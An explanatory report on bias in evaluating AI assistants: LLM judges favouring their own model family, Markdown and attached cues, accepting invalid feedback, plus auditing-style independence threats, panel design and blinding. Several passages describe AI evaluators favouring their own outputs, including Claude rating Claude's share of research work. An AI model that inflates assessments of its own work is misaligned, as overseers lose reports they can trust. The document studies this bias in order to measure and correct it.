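Models from one developer often have similar training, so an evaluator might favour its relatives as well as itself. Katoch and colleagues estimated this effect together with several others, using verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. Their model for pairs of replies has this form:

Log-odds that A beats B = ability of A − ability of B + position effect + evaluator's affinity for A − evaluator's affinity for B

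The model for paired comparisons also includes a term for length, and a companion model for single scores accounts for severity. The estimated affinity for models of GPT-4's own family was 0.411, which would raise such a model's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to about 60%. A reply one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 54% of the time, as would a reply shown second. The printed 95% interval for the position effect, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The upper limit may be a misprint for −0.076, which would put the estimate, −0.165, in the middle of the interval.

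The affinity estimate has no interval. More seriously, if GPT-4 gave all the verdicts, they alone cannot distinguish GPT-4 favouring OpenAI's models from those models being better. Adding 0.4 to the ability of every OpenAI model and subtracting 0.4 from the affinity would fit the paired verdicts equally well. Separating the two requires another evaluator, such as a person or a model from a different family, or an extra assumption. The models affiliated with a provider also received the largest upward corrections, which is odd because removing favouritism should lower their scores.

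Soumik had models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compare replies by different models. On 50 pairs of replies by Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, the evaluators did not consistently favour replies from their own model family. Anyone running an evaluation therefore can't assume that a Google model will favour Google's replies, and has to test the particular model they plan to use.

### Formatting and attached notes

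Some of an evaluator's apparent bias towards models from its own family may be a preference for a certain format. Soumik showed evaluators the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik then calculated the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| Evaluator | Preference for Markdown |
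|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Formatting can make advice easier to follow, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every evaluator except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This is weak evidence about what readers prefer, since the two agreed on only 53% of pairs. Soumik ran the experiments in spring 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

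In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues used 4,500 questions to test how surface cues affect seven AI evaluators' scores. Some cues were notes attached to an otherwise unchanged answer. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring from 1 to 10, marked answers down by an average of 1.56 points when a note said that most earlier reviewers disliked them. It took off 0.94 when the note attributed the answer to an extremist and 0.57 when the note called it unreviewed AI output. Unfavourable cues lowered scores in all seven models, by averages from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues had much less effect, and a note saying that most reviewers liked an answer lowered Llama's scores.

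A bad review can be evidence about an answer, so Xu and colleagues also had three graduate students compare answers with and without the cues. The students rated 250 pairs for each of four cues, on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. Their average ratings for overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99.

But the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, while the models scored one version at a time. The researchers also did not test people on labels such as "GPT-4" and "GPT-2". In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where people rated comments without a side-by-side comparison, a label changed their scores. The students' ratings therefore do not show that people in general can ignore a label.

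Xu and colleagues then studied the activations inside three of the models. Activations are lists of numbers that represent a text and change as the model processes it. Each cue shifted them in a characteristic direction. Adding this shift to the activations for an unmarked answer lowered its score, and subtracting it from those for a marked answer returned the score nearly to its original level. A random shift of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

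This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between activations and scores would be, though Xu and colleagues do not claim that cues work only in this way. They also used the shifts to predict when an evaluator would mark an answer down. On three benchmarks not used to build it, the predictor scored 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. An organiser needs access to the evaluator's activations to use this method.

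### Accepting wrong answers

Model evaluators can judge an attached note harshly and still miss mistakes in the answer itself. Jain and colleagues had 14 models check feedback on students' Python programs. For feedback from six of those models, they compared the verdicts with experts' labels. Most evaluators accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the researchers call agreeableness bias. Im similarly found that an ordinary AI evaluator passed nearly every forbidden change.

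An evaluator can have high overall accuracy and still miss most invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so an evaluator that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. One that accepted 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time. Organisers should therefore report accuracy on valid and invalid items separately.

Stricter evaluators can also reject more valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of invalid feedback, the most of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, the least of any. Jain and colleagues studied a single task, so the rates may differ for advice to tenants.

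### Comparing the remedies

The simplest response to self-preference is to have a model from another family judge A's replies. This removes A's influence on its own score, but models from different companies share many tendencies. Evaluators from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured Markdown in Soumik's tests, so a panel of the three would probably favour it too. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among all 14 models caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. When any four votes were enough to reject feedback, the panel caught 30.9% of invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. But the researchers needed experts' labels to find that four was the best number.

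Another option is to change the instructions. Soumik compared evaluators' verdicts with human choices on 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 adversarial pairs, in which one reply is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. In his combined method, the model is given a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) and told to reason step by step. The model judges each pair in both orders, and the result is recorded as a tie if the two verdicts disagree. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human choices.

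| Evaluator | Ordinary pairs, plain prompt | Ordinary pairs, combined method | Adversarial pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, reasoning only | Adversarial pairs, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
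| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

The combined method helped three evaluators on ordinary pairs but hurt three on adversarial ones. People had called 24% of the ordinary pairs ties, so a tie was often the right verdict there, but it was always wrong for an adversarial pair. A rubric alone produced no significant gain on ordinary pairs and lowered Llama's agreement on adversarial pairs by 8 points.

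Agreement with people can also rise while a bias gets worse. The combined method improved Claude's agreement on ordinary pairs by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49, though Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that such reasoning reduces self-preference. Asking for more elaborate answers can also add errors. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave newer models probability problems and found that asking them to weight several of their own estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

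Jain and colleagues' most accurate method estimates each evaluator's error rates and corrects for them:

Share accepted = share valid × rate of accepting valid items + share invalid × rate of accepting invalid items

Suppose an evaluator accepts 96% of good tenancy advice and 75% of bad advice, and passes 90% of B's replies. The share of B's replies that are good is then (0.90 − 0.75) ÷ (0.96 − 0.75), or about 71%. When calibrated on labelled output from five models, this approach reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the four-vote veto.

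The correction is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the evaluator actually accepts 70% of bad advice, the corrected figure becomes 77%. Jain and colleagues also assume that an evaluator's error rates are much the same whichever model it judges, and self-preference would violate that assumption. Suppose 71% of A's replies are also good, but A is the evaluator and accepts 85% of its own bad replies. It will pass about 93% of its replies, and the correction will estimate that 85% are good. The organiser needs independently checked replies from A itself to detect this overestimate.

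### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of automated research in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings.

Hiding the source eliminated self-preference in Chae and colleagues' experiment, but it would be difficult here because the evaluator has to decide how much of the work Claude did. An evaluator that overstates Claude's part would inflate the index, and one that holds Claude to a stricter standard would lower it.

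If the evaluator credited Claude with leading a fixed share of the work that people led, the February figure implies that share was below about 1%. But the error could have grown by August, because as Claude does more, more projects fall near the line between assisting and leading, where a small bias can change the verdict. Switching to a different rating model between the two months could also have affected the comparison.

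Anthropic could ask experienced researchers and another company's model to rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the first ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. Outsiders would therefore need access to the projects' records.

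The researchers who check the index should see who proposed each experiment and who changed the plan when one failed, because asking people how much Claude helped would not be enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

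## Choosing and preparing evaluators

An organiser who has measured a bias can sometimes avoid it by choosing different evaluators or preparing them differently. Auditors have long worked on the problem of choosing evaluators, because they check the accounts of companies that pay them.

### Five threats to independence

Professional bodies around the world adopt the code of ethics published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), for example, incorporates the 2025 edition of the IESBA code. IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012) requires accountants to identify, evaluate and address threats to their principles. One reason for this approach is that accountants given a list of banned situations might conclude that anything not on it is allowed. The code names five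 kinds of threat, and each has a counterpart in the evaluation of assistant A.

| Threat | In auditing | In evaluating assistant A |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor has a financial or other interest in the result | An evaluator owns shares in A's developer |
| Self-review | The auditor assesses work that she or her firm did | An engineer rates warnings that she wrote for A |
| Advocacy | The auditor has promoted the client's position | An evaluator has defended A's safety in public |
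| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | An evaluator has worked beside A's developers for years |
| Intimidation | Pressure keeps the auditor from judging objectively | The developer can withdraw an evaluator's access after a bad report |

The code's "familiarity" concerns closeness to people, such as friendship with staff at A's developer. An evaluator can have such a friendship without being used to A's layout, and vice versa. An AI model that scores its own replies is a case of self-review.

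An employee of A's developer may face all five threats. An outside firm that the developer pays has less to lose from any one verdict, but it probably wants another contract. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access to its staff and unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to accept embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

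Embedding an evaluator with a developer can reduce self-interest if someone other than the developer pays her. But it increases the threat from familiarity, because she gets to know the people whose work she judges. It also leaves room for intimidation if the developer can remove her. The label "embedded" therefore matters less than who pays the evaluator, who can end her access, and whether she can publish findings the developer dislikes.

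A law that requires audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, reduces one of these pressures, because a developer cannot respond to a bad report by giving up audits. But if the developer still chooses its auditor, it can look for a more lenient one next time.

### Rotation and what it costs

The accountants' code deals with long association partly by requiring people to rotate off a client's audit. At listed companies and others of wide public interest, a partner can serve in a key role on the audit for at most seven years. A partner who led the audit must then stay off it for five years. The rule applies to individuals, so the same firm can keep the client.

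Evidence on whether long relationships harm audits is mixed. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared companies by how long they had used the same audit firm. Financial reports were of lower quality in the second and third years than in the fourth to eighth, but they found no decline from the ninth year on. Carey and Simnett (2006) studied individual audit partners in Australia and found that those who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that a company in distress might fail. But long service had no clear association with unusual accruals, a common sign that managers have adjusted reported profits. Neither team could assign auditors to companies at random, and companies that keep an auditor for a decade may differ in other ways from those that don't.

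The poor results in the early years suggest that auditors need time to learn about a client. An evaluator who has spent two years inside A's developer may know which logs are incomplete and which engineer will admit that a test was badly designed. Her replacement could accept a false explanation that she would have recognised. An organiser can keep some of this knowledge by replacing half the team at a time and having departing evaluators work alongside their successors for a month. A second evaluator who has never worked at the developer could also review the main findings.

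Seven years is probably too long for AI evaluators, since a developer may replace its models many times in that period. However, a new model should not restart the count, because the evaluator's friendships with the developer's staff continue across releases.

### Composing the panel

Most evaluators of tenancy advice will have no connection with A's developer, but they may still have a stake in the advice. People who neither rent nor let may know too little about tenancy disputes, so the panel should also include tenants and landlords.

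The organiser also has to include users of both A and B among the landlords and among the tenants. If all the landlords use A and all the tenants use B, a high score for A from landlords could reflect either their interests as landlords or their habit of using A. She can avoid this by recruiting four people for each combination, such as four tenants who use A.

| | Use A daily | Use B daily | Use neither | Total |
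|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Landlords | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

With this panel she can compare landlords who use A with landlords who use B, and tenants who use A with landlords who use A. She still has to check each group for missing viewpoints, such as that of tenants who recently arrived from abroad. Equal groups make comparisons easier, but they may not match each group's share of the people the advice affects. How much weight each group should have in the final score is a separate decision.

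### How many evaluators does each reply need?

Many organisers count ratings when they should also count people. Suppose evaluators score both assistants' replies to each request, and the organiser subtracts B's score from A's. Each evaluator has a personal leaning towards one assistant, and these leanings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference also varies from one request to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If no two evaluators see the same request, then

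Variance of the average difference = 0.6² ÷ number of evaluators + 1.2² ÷ total number of comparisons

The organiser can afford 400 comparisons and can divide them in several ways.

| Evaluators | Requests each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | ±0.60 |
| 20 | 20 | ±0.29 |
| 40 | 10 | ±0.22 |

If she ignored the evaluators' personal leanings and treated all 400 comparisons as independent, she would calculate a margin of ±0.13 in every case. With four evaluators, that is less than a quarter of the true margin, so she could easily report that A is better when those four just happen to prefer it.

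This mistake is common in AI research, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and often publish no identifiers showing which ratings came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues used datasets that have these identifiers. In one, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. In another, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, in batches of 20.

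From these ratings they built two imaginary AI systems. The first system's labels were real human ratings, drawn at random. The second system's labels came from the same source, but they replaced a fraction of them with random ones. This made the first system better by construction, and they tested how many ratings it would take to show the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They ran the simulation once with new evaluators for each item and once keeping the same evaluators across items. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings needed when 30% of the second system's labels were random, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

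| Data and measure | Evaluators drawn afresh | Evaluators followed across items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of conversations, average error in the spread of labels | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| Toxicity of comments, average error in the spread of labels | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |
| Toxicity of comments, share of most common labels matched | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |

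Tracking individual evaluators across items made every result in the table less certain or increased the number of ratings needed. When only 20% of the labels were random, the comparison of most common labels for the safety data never reached significance, even with 50,000 ratings, although 25,000 had seemed enough when evaluators were drawn afresh.

An organiser who wants to know how far people disagree about a reply needs many scores for it, while one who only wants to know the most common label may do better to cover more items, as the last row shows. These figures also can't be applied directly to a tenancy panel. At 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover ten conversations, which could hardly represent everything people ask an assistant. Pandita and colleagues also had to reuse the same people's ratings to simulate larger panels, and a real AI system's mistakes are unlikely to be as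 random as those they inserted.

Still, three to five scores per reply look too few for a question that divides people. With the panel of 36, the organiser could use 40 disputes and give each one to nine people, one from every combination in the table above. Each person would judge ten disputes, and every reply would get three scores from tenants, three from landlords and three from the rest. Three scores are not enough to show how tenants see a particular reply, so all 36 should also judge a few disputes that are likely to split them.

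### Telling people to be fair

The easiest way to prepare evaluators is to tell them to be objective, but they have to notice their biases before they can put them aside. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. In one of their studies, Stanford students compared themselves with their fellow students on several personal qualities, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then told them that people commonly overrate themselves. Only about a quarter of those who had rated themselves above average accepted that a more objective measure would give them lower ratings. The others stood by their ratings or thought they had been too modest.

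A more specific instruction can work better. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found the study that confirmed its own view more convincing. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two remedies for this bias. They asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

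Asking people to consider opposite results reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. In a second experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality and tended to look for evidence that would confirm it. Materials that made the opposite impression easier to keep in mind again reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. The two experiments had 150 participants in total. Those told to be fair presumably thought they already were, whereas the question about opposite results gave people something specific to do.

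The landlord who finds B's draft letter "threatening" can likewise ask himself whether he would use that word if B had written the same letter for a landlord to send to a tenant. Evaluators can answer this question while they score, without waiting for the organiser to construct a matching case.

Considering the opposite also helps against anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts relied less on a figure they had heard if they first listed reasons why it might be wrong. But the effects can be modest. In an experiment described in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing information that inflated their ratings. Considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation, but did not significantly change the service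 rating. The cost result is significant at the usual threshold only under a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that ratings can only fall.

The way the technique works may also limit its use. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes two possible mechanisms. People may settle on an answer between their first one and the alternative, or they may become less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either would help an evaluator whose first score was too extreme. But if B gives a tenant a deadline that has already passed, and the evaluator rightly scores the reply 1, considering the opposite could move her to a less accurate score of 3.

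### Imagining the other side, or asking them

Hume and Smith both wanted judges to imagine being in other people's situations, and most people expect this to help them understand others. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 people about tests of how well participants understand another person. About 68% predicted that participants would be more accurate if they took the other person's perspective.

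The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent benefit from telling participants to imagine the other person's perspective. Some participants had to read emotions from faces or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or detect lies. Others predicted the preferences of strangers, friends or partners. Across all the experiments, the instruction lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

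The last experiment added a third approach. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the questions.

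| Preparation | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about half the questions (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asking about all the questions | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The gap between 4.90 and 3.95 could be due to chance. On another measure, however, imagining made predictions significantly worse. They were an average of 1.71 points from the partner's answer, instead of 1.46. There was a clear benefit from asking, but only on the questions the couples had discussed. This is unsurprising, since people had just heard those answers, although they had to convert them from words to numbers. More surprisingly, they hardly noticed the benefit. People who had asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.30 for those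 who could use any strategy. An organiser therefore shouldn't rely on evaluators to say which preparation helped them.

In a separate task, imagination did make people less likely to assume that someone else knew what they knew. Eyal and colleagues point out that reducing this sort of self-centred error does not always make people more accurate. Many couples have similar opinions, so someone who assumes that her partner agrees with her will often be right. If she tries hard to think of how he differs from her, she may invent differences.

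When people have opposed interests, the differences they invent can be unflattering. Eyal and colleagues describe earlier research in which negotiators who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley warns that taking the other side's perspective can drive opposing sides further apart. A landlord who imagines being the tenant might picture someone trying to avoid paying for damage, and trust the tenant less than before.

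These experiments tested whether people knew what someone else thought or felt, not how fairly they judged. Huang and colleagues' participants did become less self-serving when they reasoned as if they might be either young or old. So imagining another position may lead an evaluator to favour his own side less without teaching him anything new about the other. For that, landlords on the panel need to hear from a tenant, and tenants from a landlord.

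### Learning a common standard from worked cases

Evaluators may disagree about a reply only because they understand the scale differently. One may think 4 means "acceptable", while another gives 4 to anything with a flaw. Frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for managers who rate employees, is meant to give everyone the same understanding of the scale. The trainer explains each quality to be scored and shows examples of poor, middling and good performance. Trainees then score practice cases and compare their scores with experts' scores, and the trainer explains the differences.

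Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that this improves accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) estimated an average improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) drew on more studies and estimated 0.50. The later figure is probably safer to rely on, and is still a substantial effect for a few hours' work.

These experiments usually measured accuracy as closeness to the experts' scores, so they did not test whether the experts were right. If the housing lawyer who prepares the practice cases is too lenient towards landlords, good training will spread her leniency to all 36 evaluators, and the panel will agree more closely and look more reliable. It would be sensible to have two lawyers prepare the cases, one who usually acts for tenants and one who usually acts for landlords, and to use only the cases they agree on.

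Training also suits some questions better than others. Evaluators can learn from worked cases that a reply with the wrong deadline scores no more than 2 for accuracy. But if the trainer taught them that there was only one right answer about whether the tenant without heating should write another letter, she would remove a reasonable disagreement that the panel was meant to reveal.

### Asking evaluators what others would say

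Organisers can also reduce disagreement by asking evaluators to predict other people's verdicts instead of giving their own. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested this with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans in two experiments.

Participants read a definition of an argument and short statements on divisive topics, such as the claim that more guns mean less crime. They rated from 0 to 1 how far they agreed that each statement was an argument, whether or not they found it persuasive. They then predicted the average answer of about 1,000 other participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, by giving a range they thought it would fall in. The researchers took the midpoint as the prediction. Offering some participants a bonus for narrow, correct ranges made no notable difference.

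In the first experiment, the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for statements with a Democratic slant, and from 0.14 to 0.01 for those with a Republican slant.

| | Statements with a Democratic slant | Statements with a Republican slant |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own judgements | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Republicans' own judgements | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the two groups | 0.67 | 0.50 |
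| Democrats' predictions | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Republicans' predictions | 0.56 | 0.51 |

For the statements with a Republican slant, both groups' predictions were close to the true midpoint of 0.50. For those with a Democratic slant, the two groups also made similar predictions, but both were too low, by 0.08 and 0.11. Each group's own judgements had been only 0.05 from the midpoint. The second experiment suggests that the predictions were similar but wrong because both groups had the same mistaken idea about Republicans. When participants predicted each party's answers separately, they exaggerated how reluctant Republicans would be to call a Democratic statement an argument.

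Even the midpoint reflects only average opinion. Jakobsen and colleagues deliberately chose statements that they thought met the definition of an argument. If they were right, the correct answer for every statement was close to 1. A prediction near 0.5 was then further from the correct answer than many of the judgements it replaced.

Predictions can still be useful when an organiser has few evaluators. They varied much less than judgements did (a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.3), and in a small sample this steadiness can outweigh a slight bias. In the researchers' simulations, predictions came closer than judgements to the population's average judgement when there were fewer than 19 people per statement. With more people, the noise in the judgements averaged out, but the bias in the predictions remained. When all the people came from one party, predictions kept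 their advantage up to about 40 people.

The method also depends on knowing which groups matter. The researchers told participants that half the others were Democrats and half Republicans, and used only statements they already knew the parties differed on. If the organiser asked only what tenants and landlords would think of B's advice to demand six months' rent from a newcomer, nobody would be asked what newcomers would think.

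For a panel with plenty of evaluators, it therefore seems best to collect both answers and use the evaluators' own scores. The predictions can show where each side misunderstands the other. If landlords expect tenants to give B's letter a 7 and the tenants give it a 5, the landlords may be marking it down to offset enthusiasm the tenants don't have.

### Preparing the tenant and landlord panel

The organiser could combine these methods in a session of about two hours.

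1. Before the session, each evaluator says whether they rent or let, which assistants they use, and whether any of the five threats applies to them. The organiser excludes people with ties to either developer and assigns the others to disputes.
2. The evaluators receive a page on the law of deposits, repairs and notice periods. They then question a tenant and a landlord who have been through such disputes. Neither visitor will score any replies, so that members of the panel don't start to copy each other's opinions.
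3. They score six practice replies for legal accuracy, compare their scores with those on which the two lawyers agreed, and discuss the differences. For questions of patience or tone, the organiser explains what the scale means but gives no correct score.
4. They score the real replies alone. After each score, they ask themselves whether it would be the same if the reply had helped the other side equally well. They can revise the score, but the organiser keeps both versions.
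5. For the disputes that all 36 judge, they also predict the average score that tenants and landlords will give.

To check whether the question in step 4 is worth the time, the organiser can mix in ten replies whose legal accuracy the two lawyers have already scored, and compare the evaluators' first and revised scores with the lawyers'. If the revised scores are closer to each other but no closer to the lawyers', the question has not made the evaluators more accurate, and she should drop it.

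## Concealing and balancing what should not count

Even well-prepared evaluators react to details that should not count. If A's logo appears above a reply, someone who uses A daily will see it before she reads the advice. The organiser can hide such details before anyone scores, which is called blinding. She can balance the ones she cannot hide, such as which reply comes first, so that they help both assistants equally. Hiding a name is usually easier than working out its effect afterwards. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of blinding in medicine, holds that no analysis can reliably correct a bias once it has entered a trial. That is too pessimistic for written replies, because a label-swap test can measure the effect of a name.

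### Deciding what to hide

Before seeing any scores, the organiser lists what evaluators might learn that should not affect their judgements. For the tenancy replies, the list includes the assistant's name, its developer and price, other people's verdicts, and which assistant the organiser expects to win. She cannot include whom the advice helps, because a landlord can see that from the advice.

Each criterion needs its own list of facts that should not count. Layout should not affect a score for legal accuracy, but it may affect one for clarity. To decide whether a fact belongs on the list, the organiser can ask whether it would give an evaluator who had already checked everything in the reply a reason to change her score. A's reputation would not, so it belongs on the list. Making the list takes time and some argument, and the organiser may still leave off a fact that then keeps influencing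 scores, or hide one that evaluators need as evidence.

### Names and self-references

Removing names and logos keeps an evaluator's loyalty to a developer, or good opinion of its earlier products, from affecting the score. Someone who is not scoring replaces each name with a neutral word and looks for phrases that identify the assistant, such as "as a model trained by".

Models' names have to be hidden before evaluators first see the replies. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Carsten Eickhoff in which people judged documents from fake descriptions and did not adjust their ratings when they saw the real content. An evaluator who has seen a model's name may similarly keep her first impression after the name is hidden.

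Editing takes a few minutes per reply, and careless editing can remove advice. If B writes "I am an AI and cannot represent you at the tribunal", the tenant needs that warning, so the editor should leave it in. Gaps left by the edits can also reveal which assistant wrote a reply if only one of the two habitually mentions itself.

### Formatting

Giving both assistants' replies the same font, spacing and heading style reduces the advantage A has with people used to its layout, as well as the appeal of a polished appearance. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn that people tend to judge information as true when it is easy to take in. They add that an attractive appearance influences users heavily in one-off tests but much less over time. An evaluator who sees each reply once may therefore give more credit for appearance than a tenant who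 uses the assistant for a year.

Liking a layout is also weak evidence that it works. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they were much faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu.

Uniform formatting can, however, hide a real advantage. If B sets out the steps for recovering a deposit as a numbered list, turning the list into a paragraph makes the advice harder to follow. The organiser can keep lists in both assistants' replies and standardise only their appearance, then time how long a separate group takes to find the deadline in the original versions. Having an AI model rewrite every reply in one style would hide more of the stylistic differences, but the model might correct a mistake or add one, so a lawyer would have to check each new version. Cutting replies to the same length would remove advice, so it is better to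 correct for length statistically after scoring.

### Order, side and time of day

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft studied how workers label results for its search engine, Bing. In one large dataset, workers rated web pages on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the average score moved for reasons unrelated to the page. The last column gives the equivalent on the 1–7 scale used for A and B.

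| Influence | Change on the 0–100 scale | Equivalent on the 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most generous hour of the day compared with the harshest | 6.5 | 0.39 |
| Most generous day of the week compared with the harshest | 2.2 | 0.13 |
| One more hour in the same session | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| Fifth page seen from a website compared with the first | 2.0 | 0.12 |

These workers had passed a test, faced regular audits and earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training.

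The time of day could easily distort a comparison of A and B. In the label-swap example, A's replies were really 0.2 points better than B's. If evaluators scored all of A's replies in the early afternoon and all of B's before dawn, the timing could add almost twice that to the gap. Thomas and colleagues point out that a team can accidentally score systems at different times by scoring its existing system first and a new one later. In April 2021, one of Bing's measures fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, though it usually varied by about 0.1 from day to day. The score returned to normal when the team collected new labels. The drop coincided with a religious festival in some of the workers' countries, but the researchers could not prove the festival caused it.

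The remedy is to have evaluators score both assistants' replies to a request in the same session. The organiser therefore cannot start until both sets are ready. If she adds assistant C six months later, she will need to have evaluators rescore some of A's and B's replies alongside C's.

Fatigue is a smaller problem. As a session went on, workers gave higher and less varied scores and took less time over them. Thomas and colleagues think the workers were making less effort, since growing skill would not explain why their scores converged on good ratings. Mixing A's and B's replies spreads the effect evenly between them. Limiting session length reduces it, but requires more evaluators or more days.

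The last row of the table is evidence that familiarity can build up during scoring. Workers scored each additional page they saw from a website about half a point higher, although the pages came in roughly random order. An evaluator who sees eight of A's replies for every two of B's might likewise grow to like A's manner, even without knowing A's name, so she should see equal numbers of both.

Anchoring also affects scores within a session. When the first page a worker saw got the top label, "perfect", later pages in that session were 47% more likely to get it. When the first label was "bad", later pages were 9% more likely to be labelled "bad" and 14% less likely to be labelled "perfect". The effect faded after about ten labels. But Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which people who began with twenty good documents scored the next ones lower, presumably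 because they looked worse by comparison. Because the first replies can raise or lower later scores, the organiser cannot correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. She can instead show each evaluator the replies in a different random order, which turns a shared bias into noise that shrinks as she adds evaluators.

When evaluators compare two replies side by side, the one on the left may have an advantage. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people two pages of search results that differed only in their background, which was white on one and a glaring green that made the text hard to read on the other. The green page got 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Averaging the two gives 26.5%, which removes the effect of position if being on the left helps as much as being on the right hurts. That average is suspiciously high for a page that is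 hard to read, and some participants were probably clicking without looking.

When experienced workers compared about 5,000 pairs of ordinary results pages, being on the left increased preference for a page by only about 2%. An effect that small can still matter when two models are close. The top two models on Arena are seven points apart, which under the usual rating formula means that the first would win about 51 of 100 comparisons with the second. If the first model always appeared on the right, a 2% preference for the left could erase its lead.

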